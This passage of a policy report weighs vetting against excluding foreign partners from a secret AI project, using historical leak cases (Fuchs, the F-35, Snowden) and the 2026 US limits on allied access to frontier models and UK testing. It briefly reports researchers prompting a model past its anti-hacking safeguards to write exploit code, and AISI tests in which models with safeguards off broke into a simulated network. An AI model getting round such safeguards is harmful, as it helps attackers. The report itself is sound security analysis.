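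Vetting turns away about 83 honest employees for each thief it catches, against 624 for excluding foreigners, but it leaves twice as many thieves. Which is better depends on the quality of the checks and how much harm a theft would do. If trained spies usually passed the checks and vetting caught only 20% of thieves, eight would remain, and exclusion would start to look worthwhile for the few jobs with access to the weights. It would still be a poor policy for the thousands of engineers who never see the weights. The government could also combine the two by admitting only citizens to the innermost compartment and vetted foreigners to the rest.

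The example leaves out a disadvantage of exclusion. Some of the rejected researchers would join companies outside the project, and some would go home, perhaps to a rival's laboratory, with whatever they had already learned. The admission rule counts the value a partner brings, and here the project would give up value that its competitors might gain.

The citizenship rule for American clearances already errs towards excluding people. Ding and the OpenAI engineer were both permanent residents, so neither could normally have worked in the classified part of such a project, and neither could many of their honest colleagues. A project with allies might relax the rule a little by accepting clearances that Britain or Australia had given their own citizens. That wouldn't help researchers from China or India unless they had already become citizens of a member state.

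The timing of Ding's theft suggests that good vetting has to continue after hiring. Google hired him in 2019, and his talks with the first Chinese start-up began in about June 2022, so even a thorough check at hiring would not have found that job. Checks during his employment could have found a year of large uploads to a personal account, undeclared posts at two companies, and an application in late 2023 to a Chinese government programme that recruits specialists from abroad. Google could have spotted the uploads from its own records without asking about his nationality.

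## How secrets escaped from earlier joint programmes

The known thefts from AI companies are too few and too recent to show whether partners leak more than the lead government's own staff. Joint weapons and intelligence programmes go back more than 80 years, so investigators have had time to work out who leaked many of the secrets. Allies and contractors caused some of the worst losses, but the United States also lost a great deal through its own soldiers and computers.

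### The spy Britain vouched for

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began partly because of an ally's research. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Britain gave the committee's report to American scientists. President Roosevelt heard about it that October and told his advisers to go ahead. The same month, a Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), a conversation with a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb. Britain had therefore lost the secret before the two countries had a joint project.

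Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb work under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) gives speed and economy as the reasons, since duplicate plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. Neither country could share information about the project with a third party without the other's consent. The agreement had no rules for vetting staff, so each government cleared its own.

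Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, joined the Manhattan Project after Britain certified that he was trustworthy. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the American army officers who ran the project accepted this without asking for evidence, because Britain was a sovereign country. The British had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a communist, but couldn't check the claim. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) recounts that MI5, the British security service, cleared him despite its own concerns, and that Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him. One MI5 officer thought Fuchs would be safer in America, where he would find it harder to meet communists.

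Klaus Fuchs was already a Soviet agent when Britain sent him to work with the Americans. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he had been spying since 1942. In New York he was one of three Britons with complete access to the research on gaseous diffusion, which the United States later adopted as its only method of enriching uranium. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and extensive data on the enrichment process.

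Klaus Fuchs was hard to catch. Colleagues knew him as scrupulous about security rules. In 1947, after he moved to Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, MI5 watched him for several months and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. Investigators identified him only after codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet messages. He confessed, and in March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

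The other proven spy from the allied side was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the joint team in Canada. He gave a Soviet officer samples of enriched uranium and a report on what he knew of atomic energy. Canadian and British officials learned about him when a cipher clerk defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945. A third physicist, Bruno Pontecorvo, worked on the same Canadian team and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but nobody has proved that he spied before he left.

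The checks were weak partly because the army put much of its effort into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents rather than those of the Soviet Union, which was an ally. Another reason was that tens of thousands of people had to start work quickly. The Joint Committee nevertheless reported that American scientists agreed almost unanimously that the bomb would have taken materially longer without their British and Canadian colleagues.

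If the goal was to have a bomb before Germany, British help was probably worth the damage Fuchs did. But the Americans could have had most of that help at less risk. Only about two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, so the Americans could have asked to see the file on each of them.

### Americans who needed no ally

David Greenglass was an American machinist and army sergeant at Los Alamos who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. Soviet agents recruited him through his wife. He gave them sketches of the explosive moulds he worked on and a diagram of the bomb, but he had no scientific training and couldn't supply a formula that a Soviet official wanted. After one collection, the courier offered to visit Greenglass again, but the courier's Soviet superior said it wasn't worthwhile.

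Theodore Hall, a young Harvard physicist who worked on the plutonium bomb, was more useful to the Soviets. He contacted them himself while on leave in New York in October 1944, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* describes. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. In 1997 he said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. Better background checks might have turned up his membership of a Marxist club at Harvard, but he decided to spy after he had joined the project.

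At least one more American at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, was a spy. The FBI learned this in 1955, but he had already moved to the Soviet Union. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, his story stayed in classified files until historians found it in 2019. The laboratory still regards Fuchs as by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

Britain did less harm by sending Fuchs than it would have if no Americans had been spying. Had he stayed in Britain, Hall would still have told Moscow about the plutonium bomb. But a second source was still useful to the Soviet Union, because its officials didn't trust the first. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, suspected that the early reports from Britain were a trap. When several spies independently described the same design, a trap became much less likely. An additional partner that leaks can therefore do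 some harm even after the secret is out, by confirming it. The simple probability model leaves this out, because it treats a second theft of the same secret as harmless.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, according to Houghton, who studied wartime atomic intelligence. The Soviets were four years ahead of that estimate partly because of espionage and partly because Americans had underestimated Soviet science. In October 1946 the CIA had forecast a first bomb between 1950 and 1953, so the test came only a few months before the start of that range.

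Estimates of the time that spies saved run from six months to ten years:

| Source of the estimate | Time saved | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| William Laurence, *New York Times* science writer, after Fuchs's arrest | At least 3 years, possibly 10 | Written in shock, without Soviet evidence |
| US congressional committee, 1951 | At least 18 months | Assumed that Pontecorvo's knowledge reached Moscow; omitted Hall and Seborer |
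| Georgy Flerov, Soviet physicist | One or two years at most | He worked on the Soviet bomb and had a stake in the credit |
| Recent estimate cited in a review of Frank Close's biography of Fuchs | Six months to two years | Covers Fuchs only |

Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) describes the interview in which Flerov gave his estimate, and the last figure comes from History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. *Catching Fuchs* also recounts a quarrel in the 1990s, when former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb. Angry scientists published the secret records to show how much they had worked out themselves, but admitted that the intelligence had saved them from false trails. A CIA journal review calls the 1949 test the direct result of espionage, which is true of the design but not of the whole programme. One to two years is the most defensible range.

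The spies shortened the design work more than the industrial work. Yulii Khariton, the chief Soviet bomb designer, told Holloway that he and the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. His team still had to check everything because it couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable. The Soviets also had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and they had to close their first production reactor for a year to fix it. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found hidden in Germany in 1945, saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. The low estimates of the time saved by all the spies are also about a year.

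Soviet secrecy also reduced the value of what the spies sent. Kurchatov could show the reports to very few colleagues. In the late 1940s, two Soviet groups worked on a hydrogen bomb, and only one had Fuchs's information. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, produced the idea behind the first successful Soviet thermonuclear test. Peierls, who reviewed Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, noted that the ideas Fuchs had reported turned out to be misleading. He also listed public information among the things that helped the Soviet project, including the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb's development that the US government published in August 1945.

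### What cutting Britain off bought and cost

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed, in a note quoted in U.S. State Department records, that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war until both countries decided to end it. Congress ended it unilaterally with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share weapons data with any other country, including Britain. News of Nunn May's spying helped to harden opinion in Congress, but most members didn't know that the Quebec Agreement existed. Senator McMahon, who sponsored the act, later said that he would have written a different law if he had known about the agreement.

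Exclusion had one large, unplanned security benefit. Fuchs, the most damaging spy of the war, was in Britain and still trusted when the law took effect. For the next three years, until his arrest, he received little new American weapons research, though he went on giving Moscow British secrets and what he remembered from Los Alamos.

Shutting out Britain benefited the United States less than it seemed to at the time, because an American spy was still at work. The Joint Committee reported in 1951 that investigators knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since the middle of 1946, and that the later breaches had all happened in Britain. But Hall moved to the University of Chicago after the war and continued to pass information to the Soviets from there, according to a profile by the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

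The hydrogen bomb is another measure of how long secrecy delayed a rival. Holloway found no evidence that the working American design leaked. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later, in November 1955. Matching the first atomic bomb had taken the Soviets just over four years, with a great deal of stolen help. The comparison isn't clean, because by the 1950s they already had reactors, laboratories and experienced designers. Nor could any law hide the power of the American explosions, from which leading Soviet scientists inferred in a letter that the Americans had probably found the same principle. As with reasoning models, keeping a method secret delays rivals less once they can see that it works.

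Excluding Britain deprived the United States of some help and cost Britain a good deal of money. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, relying on scientists who had been at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. The two governments restored a limited exchange of information in 1948. In return the United States got a larger share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo and was released from its promise not to use the bomb without British consent. Fuchs's arrest later ended talks on fuller cooperation. Britain tested its first bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, more than seven years after its scientists had helped the Americans build theirs.

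Congress relaxed the law in 1954 and again in 1958, when it allowed the government to share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain had by then tested a hydrogen bomb, and it signed an agreement with the United States in July 1958 that is still in force. The condition rewarded allies with renewed access for building their own bombs, which the 1946 law had been meant to discourage and which created more laboratories for spies to attack.

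Scientists suffered as well. After Fuchs's arrest, Britain introduced positive vetting, a much more intrusive check on people in secret work, to reassure the Americans. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 kept Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years, and others lost access to classified work. Peierls had been under suspicion since 1946. MI5 intercepted his letters and telephone calls but found no evidence that he was a spy.

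### The F-35 and its many suppliers

The F-35 fighter programme resembles a modern AI project more than the atomic bomb programme does, because private companies build the aircraft and several allies helped pay for its development. The United States began with eight partner countries, and more than a thousand firms supply parts. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of design and electronics data, largely through contractors' networks. Ladish describes the same campaign, in which the thieves moved from one weakly defended firm to the next. The most sensitive files were reportedly on computers with no internet connection, and the intruders don't seem to have reached them. Nobody outside China can say how many years the stolen data saved China's own stealth aircraft programmes.

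In 2016 an intruder stole about 30 gigabytes of data from an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, four levels down the supply chain from the main contractor. The data covered the F-35, a maritime patrol aircraft, a transport plane, a guided-bomb kit and several naval ships. One person looked after all the firm's computers. The firm hadn't installed a year-old security update, and some of its internet-facing systems still had default passwords such as "admin" and "guest". An Australian official said at a 2017 conference that the files were sensitive and covered by export controls but not classified. Australia has never publicly named the culprit.

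These files leaked from the computers of a firm the main contractor had probably never dealt with, not from those of the American or Australian government. To prevent this, the main contractor would have had to know what was on that firm's machines. A stricter test for admitting countries wouldn't have helped, since Australia is one of the closest American allies.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme to prevent a loss of secrets. Turkey had been a partner since 2002 and planned to buy 100 jets, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In July 2019 it began receiving a Russian air defence system, the S-400, and the White House announced its removal five days after the first delivery. The Americans feared that if Turkey operated both, the S-400's radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35, and that Russian technicians could learn from it.

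When the United States announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme, it could keep the jets that Turkey had bought because they were still in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training on them. It couldn't take back the knowledge that Turkish engineers had already gained. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding other suppliers, and Turkish firms went on delivering parts for some time after the announcement. A partner that makes an essential component can therefore stay in a programme after the lead government has decided that it is a risk.

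### Shared intelligence

Jeffrey Delisle, a sub-lieutenant in the Canadian navy, worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax. In July 2007, short of money and with his marriage failing, he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. For more than four years he searched a network that the Five Eyes countries share, copied what he found about Russia, and carried it out on a floppy disk or memory stick. The Russians paid him about $3,000 a month. The FBI alerted Canada, police arrested him in January 2012, and a court sentenced him to 20 years.

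Canada was a trusted ally with its own vetting system, and Delisle had a Top Secret clearance. The problem was his access, which let one officer in Halifax read and copy reports that four other governments had contributed. He leaked American, British and Australian secrets as well as Canadian ones, and the third-party rule did not protect those governments from a member's own officer.

Edward Snowden took far more while working for a contractor to the lead government. In 2013 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton employed him at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, where he had the broad access of a system administrator. American officials estimated that he copied about 1.5 million documents. He gave many of them to journalists, who published details of American surveillance and of secret work by Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ. The American decision to clear him therefore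 exposed British secrets, as a British clearance decision had exposed American ones in 1944.

Edward Snowden's job as a system administrator probably mattered more than his employer, because a civil servant with the same access could have copied the same files. In response, the NSA's director announced that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate much of their work. The agency also required two people for some sensitive tasks. These measures apply to both government staff and contractors.

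### The lead government's own losses

A partner might reasonably ask whether its secrets would be safe with the United States. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen 22 million records and 5.6 million people's fingerprints from the Office of Personnel Management, which kept the clearance files. American officials have blamed China. The agency failed to protect the files, but the break-in began with a log-in belonging to a contractor that carried out background checks, so the breach was not purely a government failure.

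A spy service could use the stolen clearance forms, which included those of contractors' employees, to choose whom to blackmail. The CIA reportedly withdrew some officers from the American embassy in Beijing because of the theft. A government that vets an AI company's whole staff creates the same kind of file about them.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified documents without the involvement of any partner. From 2022 he posted them to a private chat group on Discord, a messaging service, apparently to impress his friends. The documents spread to the wider internet in early 2023. Some dealt with the war in Ukraine, and others revealed private discussions inside allied governments, including South Korea's. His superiors had seen him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but nobody took away his access.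 A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024, and the Air Force disciplined 15 other people.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who let the secrets out | What got out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1942–49 | Scientist sent by an ally | Bomb design, uranium enrichment | 14-year sentence; end of US–UK sharing talks |
| Alan Nunn May, 1945 | Scientist on an allied team | Uranium samples, reactor research | 10-year sentence; a harder line in Congress |
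| Theodore Hall, from 1944 | Lead government's physicist | Plutonium bomb information | No charge |
| David Greenglass, 1944–46 | Lead government's soldier | Sketches of the bomb and its explosive moulds | Guilty plea |
| Oscar Seborer, 1940s | Lead government's staff at Los Alamos | Bomb research, details uncertain | Escape to the Soviet Union |
| F-35 contractors, about 2007–09 | American contractors' networks | Terabytes of design data | Tighter rules for contractors |
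| F-35 subcontractor, 2016 | Small firm in an allied country | 30 gigabytes of unclassified data | Public warning by Australia |
| Turkey and the F-35, 2019 | Ally; no known leak | Nothing known | Removal from the programme |
| Jeffrey Delisle, 2007–12 | Ally's naval officer | Five Eyes intelligence | 20-year sentence |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor's employee | NSA and GCHQ documents | Fewer administrators; asylum in Russia |
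| Personnel office, disclosed 2015 | Lead government's network, through a contractor's log-in | 22 million people's records | Director's resignation; new vetting agency |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Lead government's airman | Reports on Ukraine and allies | 15-year sentence |

Leaving out Turkey, five of the 11 losses came from the lead government's own staff or systems, three from allies' staff and three from contractors. Excluding partners therefore wouldn't have stopped all the leaks, but this count can't show how many more leaks each partner added. A different set of 11 equally famous cases could also give a different split.

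The record also includes only spies who were caught or later confessed. In 1951 the Joint Committee listed four people who had betrayed atomic secrets from the inside, three of whom had come through Britain or Canada. Senator John Bricker, a member of the committee, had said that Fuchs's arrest made him more certain he was right to oppose foreign scientists on atomic projects. The list seemed to support excluding them, but it left out two of the four Los Alamos spies now known. Until 1995 the public knew only of Fuchs and Greenglass there, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019). Hall and Seborer were identified later, and three of the four were Americans. Others escaped punishment even when investigators suspected them. Clarence Hiskey, an American chemist on the project, never faced an espionage charge, and Arthur Adams, a Soviet agent in contact with him,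 fled while the FBI was following him, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

Programmes that kept their secrets are missing too, because they produce no scandal. Britain's wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park employed thousands of people and shared its results with the Americans, and Germany never found out that Britain was reading its messages. The Soviet Union did find out, because one of its agents worked there for a time.

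The table also can't give the rate at which partners leak, because nobody knows how many allied officers or contractors had similar access and stayed loyal. The Manhattan Project comes closest to having a known total. According to the Joint Committee, about 200,000 people took part, but only a few hundred knew enough to give Russia sweeping information of vital importance. If 300 did, the three spies the committee considered proven were 1% of them, which is 100 times the rate of one in 10,000 assumed in the earlier example of a company's cleared staff. The true figure may be higher, since the committee didn't know about Hall. But many scientists during the war saw Russia as an ally, so it would be a mistake to apply this rate directly to AI laboratories.

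### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Half of the best evidence comes from the atomic bomb project, which some writers think is the wrong comparison for AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, shows how common the comparison has become. In February 2025, for example, Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison helps in one respect, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. But the head of a company releases a product, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a powerful general tool to the public.

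In 1943 almost everything about the bomb was secret from the start, and the Manhattan Project was a new organisation, divided into compartments so that most workers did not know what they were making. A classified AI project would begin with researchers who have worked for several rival firms and with methods that some of those firms already use in products. Many of its early secrets would have existed for years outside any classified system. The Manhattan Project therefore probably makes an AI project look easier to keep secret than it would be.

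The F-35 and Snowden cases partly answer this objection. Both involved private firms with other customers, ordinary office networks and staff who changed jobs, and these firms had weaknesses much like those of AI companies. Even without the nuclear cases of Fuchs and Hall, there were still losses through allies, contractors and the lead government.

The more serious difference is that a thief who copies model weights has a finished product, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to turn stolen designs into a bomb. The estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years is therefore a poor guide to what the thief would gain.

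Easy copying also changes who could be a dangerous spy. The Joint Committee thought that major atomic espionage required a trained scientist, because an ordinary worker couldn't understand or explain the main secrets. This is why Greenglass was less useful to the Soviets than Fuchs. But a technician can copy model weights without understanding them. If several partners held the weights at their sites, the potential spies would include data-centre engineers, repair staff and system administrators, which Snowden had been, as well as the few hundred researchers who knew the methods.

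Algorithmic secrets are much more like atomic ones, because a thief needs skilled people and materials to use them, as the Soviet Union needed Kurchatov's team and uranium. If methods improve at the rate RAND gives, stealing 18 months' worth of improvements would help a rival as much as an almost fivefold increase in computing power. The nuclear cases are a reasonable guide to this kind of theft, especially in showing that a capable rival would eventually have found most of the methods itself.

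Defences also need to account for how quickly model weights can be stolen. Fuchs passed on secrets for about seven years and Delisle for more than four, so catching either of them a year earlier would have protected a good deal of information. Arresting a thief the day after they copied a set of weights would not protect that model. Many of the methods that exposed the atomic spies, such as codebreaking, defectors and surveillance, worked only after the secrets had gone. A project that shares weights with partners would need alarms and copying limits that work within hours at every site that holds the weights.

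## What happened when the United States limited allied access in 2026

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cut every ally off from two of the most capable AI models with a letter to one company. Cutting Britain off from American atomic research in 1946 had taken an act of Congress. In September 2026 the White House asked two companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests them, until American agencies had finished their own tests. Both restrictions covered finished commercial models, so no ally lost a place in a secret project, but they are recent evidence of how the United States treats close allies when it thinks a model is dangerous.

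### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber-defence programme.

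At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Lutnick's letter required a government licence for any such use and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

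The order relied on export law, which can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this rule fits most users of an AI model, because someone who only asks the model questions never sees the underlying technology. That reasoning does not cover an employee who works directly with the weights. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

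Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days later. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. The administration refused, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. An unnamed official told the Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical". This account of the refusal relies on anonymous sources in one newspaper, though the controls did stay in place for all the allies.

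OpenAI was affected too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude can't explain a similar request to its main competitor.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

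Allied organisations still couldn't get Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored access only for a set of American organisations and was still discussing its other partners, including the foreign ones, with the government. The legal ban had lasted 18 days, but a less formal restriction continued after it ended. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

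### The dispute over British testing

AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. It did not get to test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chairman of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

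On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American agencies must have finished reviewing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 early enough for AISI to test them before release too.

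The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was at least 40 days for Anthropic's most powerful model, because AISI had already missed its launch on 1 September.

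AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so its access depends on goodwill from the companies and now also from the White House. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so it was still testing OpenAI's latest models at the end of the year.

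### Were these security reasons about allies?

American officials gave several reasons for the restrictions, and most of them would apply however trustworthy the allies were.

| Reason | Where it came from | Is it about allies? |
|---|---|---|
| A user could get round Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic's understanding of the June order | No, because an American could do the same |
| "Diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach an adversary | Lutnick's letters lifting the controls | Partly, because an ally could be the route, but no official named one |
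| American systems should be secured first | A senior official, in September | No, it decides who gets protection first |
| The developers are American | The same official | No |

The concern about safeguards began when researchers at Amazon, an American partner, prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also rejects more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but even if it was serious, a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy because Americans could have exploited the model's weakness too.

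Diversion matters more to anyone choosing partners. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). The government hasn't published that evaluation. Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to formally approve such letters. The diplomats and military officers who know most about how allies handle American secrets may therefore have had no formal say.

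The June exemptions better indicate what officials feared. After 26 June, a Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a company in Canada could not. The government was apparently more comfortable with foreigners supervised by an American employer than with foreign organisations. That is a more sensible security rule than a ban based on nationality, and officials could adopt it without suspecting Canada of spying.

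The September request might have had a security reason that officials didn't state. AISI sometimes tests models with their safeguards switched off, so its staff can learn how a model attacks a network before the network's owners fix the weaknesses. A leak at that stage could help an attacker. Mint suggested the request could reflect concern about giving foreign governments early access, but no official publicly accused AISI of leaking anything. British officials quoted in the Financial Times saw the loss of Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

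### What the restrictions cost

Under the restrictions, Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access to its newest models for two weeks. Legion, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued because its developers in Canada had also lost access, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. A government project that applied the same rule to its staff would lose many of the researchers it most needed.

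On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses was months away. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* reports that they advised organisations to use AI in their own security work. Nobody could use Mythos 5 at the time. Four days later, approved American organisations regained access, but allied cyber defenders did not.

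Delay matters because attackers will eventually get similar models without anyone's permission. AI Security Institute researchers found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A defender who received Mythos 5 in June would have had at least four months to find and fix weaknesses, while one who had to wait until October might have had none.

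The restrictions also reduced outside testing, at least for Mythos 5.1. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American government's civilian testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The budget comparison understates American capacity, because the National Security Agency also helps judge models' hacking abilities. But the agency's work is secret, so companies and allies learn little from it.

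In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in AISI's tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with help from an American security firm. It took five months to design, build and secure.

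Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The models started with a connection to the network but no valid log-in, and had to obtain the main administrator's password data for the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run.

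The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems from outside. The simulated network was small and had no real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI considers its results a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before.

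Withholding the best attacking models from allies puts the lead government's own secrets at risk as well as theirs. A partner whose network holds part of a project needs to test that network against those models before an enemy does. Without them, the project's weakest members are easier to break into. The lead government could run the tests itself, but its staff would need access to allied networks, which the allies might refuse.

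### Priority for allies, or caution?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argued after the November midterm elections that Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access to the best American AI tools. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a summary of a newspaper interview, she said the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from allies whose intelligence cooperation the United States relies on. She also wants a unified set of Western software tools.

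Trahan argues more from loyalty and shared interests than from security. The United States does depend on these allies for intelligence, but that doesn't mean a model would be as safe with their agencies and contractors as with American ones. The Canadian naval officer Jeffrey Delisle, for example, sold Five Eyes secrets to Russia for more than four years. Trahan's argument is stronger for access through a company's servers, which the company can monitor and cut off, than for anything an ally would hold itself.

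David Wroe, who works on AI security at the organisation Good Ancestors, welcomed Trahan's comments but said he understood why American companies and officials wanted to be careful about access to such powerful tools. The AISI tests support this caution, because a model that can take over a research network for $168 would be dangerous if someone stole a partner's log-in, and each additional organisation with access has log-ins that could be stolen. In the House of Lords, one member defended the June order, saying that Washington had acted urgently on a security flaw with the laws it had and that American companies had lost access to the models too.

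The two positions are compatible if allies get early access to the tools under the same checks as American organisations. The June order did not distinguish allies from other foreigners, so a British intelligence agency fell under the same rule as a Russian citizen.

### Have allies started to build their own?

So far, allied governments have talked about independence more than they have funded it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that four days after the June order, a British minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in AI capabilities of its own. This consists of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. These programmes existed before the order, so they weren't a response to it.

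Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, urged the government to let the institute train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to raise the idea with her department. A model trained on that budget might be useful for public services but would be very unlikely to replace Mythos 5, since even GPT-4, which is several generations old, reportedly cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

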